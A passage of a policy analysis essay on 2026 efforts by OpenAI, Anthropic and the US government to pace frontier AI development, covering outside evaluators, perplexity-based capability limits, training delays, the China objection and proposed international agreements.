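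This partly supports Anthropic's idea of a race to the top. Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's, and two months later OpenAI did let in outside evaluators. But the accord gave OpenAI another reason to do so, and it copied a weaker version. Letting in evaluators also doesn't slow a company down much, so it is probably easier to copy than a delay.

Companies have made less progress on common standards. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, proposed a mechanism to link national and international standards, with shared measurements and rules for reporting incidents. Ten weeks later, Altman and Brockman were still making proposals in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. A developer would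 have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI had published its scores a week earlier. If its rivals did the same, each company could see roughly how fast the others were progressing. But better tools or more time to reason can also make a model more useful, and its perplexity might not reflect this.

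Constantin points out that the proposal includes no first limit, nobody to check compliance, and no penalty. A joint standards body would need all three. Altman and Brockman also view competition more favourably than Pachocki had, writing that from a commercial point of view it "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". They still want shared rules, so that careful developers don't get left behind.

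| What the company did | When, in 2026 | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training for two weeks | From late July | Security incident |
| OpenAI put off selling shares | September | Safety work, by Altman's account |
| Anthropic brought in Accenture and METR | September and October | Amodei's first essay |
| OpenAI paused training again | September | Security incident |
| OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors | November | Altman's promise and the White House accord |
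| Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Announced in November | The policy in Amodei's essays, perhaps with its research threshold |
| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait | Announced in November | The policy in Amodei's essays |

### Washington and the objection about China

The US government rejected a general slowdown. On 8 September, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Later that month, President Trump told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". He said others wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

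These two arguments don't fit together very well. Bessent implied that China is close behind, in which case even a short delay might be damaging, while Trump claimed that the United States is a long way ahead, which would leave time for several. Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months at most falls between the two, and by his own rule it leaves room for a modest slowdown.

The administration did act on safety in other ways. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September, he agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. Amodei welcomed a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and the White House accord covers evaluators. Nolan reports that export controls had already led to the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These interruptions, which neither company chose, show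 that the government can slow individual companies even while it refuses to slow the industry.

The objection that China wouldn't slow down is serious. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, and critics such as David Sacks argued that American restraint would let China catch up. Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government.

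Amodei has two replies. One is to preserve the American lead by other means, mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips, which Anthropic had asked for long before it wanted to slow down. The other is to seek agreements with China, beginning with the easiest. ABC News describes three levels:

- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
- tests for dangerous capabilities before release, possibly run through a global standards body;
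- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to Cold War limits on missiles.

He expects the last to be the hardest, though he argues that each side would lose little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". That seems right if both sides comply. But missiles are easier to count than the hours an AI model spends improving its successor, and China would have to trust an inspection system that American companies have only just begun to try on themselves.

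The objection is much weaker against what companies have done. A six-week delay by one company doesn't give China the lead, and outside evaluators barely slow anyone down. The objection matters more for a slowdown of a year or two, which Amodei thought would do the most good. He estimates that the lead over China is at most a year, so a delay that long would erase it unless China slowed down too or export controls widened the gap.

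### Whether the promises have reached company policy

Amodei's second essay proposes five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. He describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following these rules, which "we hope to formalize over time". This implies that the delay and the 14-day wait weren't yet formal policy at the end of November. Anthropic could drop either one without revising its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders would have no old and new versions of the policy to compare.

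OpenAI's November essay is closer in form to a set of principles. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. This is stronger than the passage in OpenAI's April principles about solving serious problems before proceeding. But the essay proposes limits for companies to agree on together, and OpenAI didn't promise to observe any of them on its own.

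Musk and Hassabis offered only social media posts. Hassabis did not explain in his endorsement how Google would combine a slower pace with the "rapid iteration" it praises in its 2025 principles.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, repeats the objection that Anthropic's race to the top makes its rivals hurry too, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Alex Bores, a member of New York's legislature, warned in September that technology companies have often said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

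Anthropic could address some of these doubts by writing the 14-day wait into its policy. The rule already specifies how long the wait lasts and what triggers it, and METR's staff inside the company could check whether researchers had followed it. Anthropic would still have to define which models advance the frontier, since a narrow definition would let it skip the wait.
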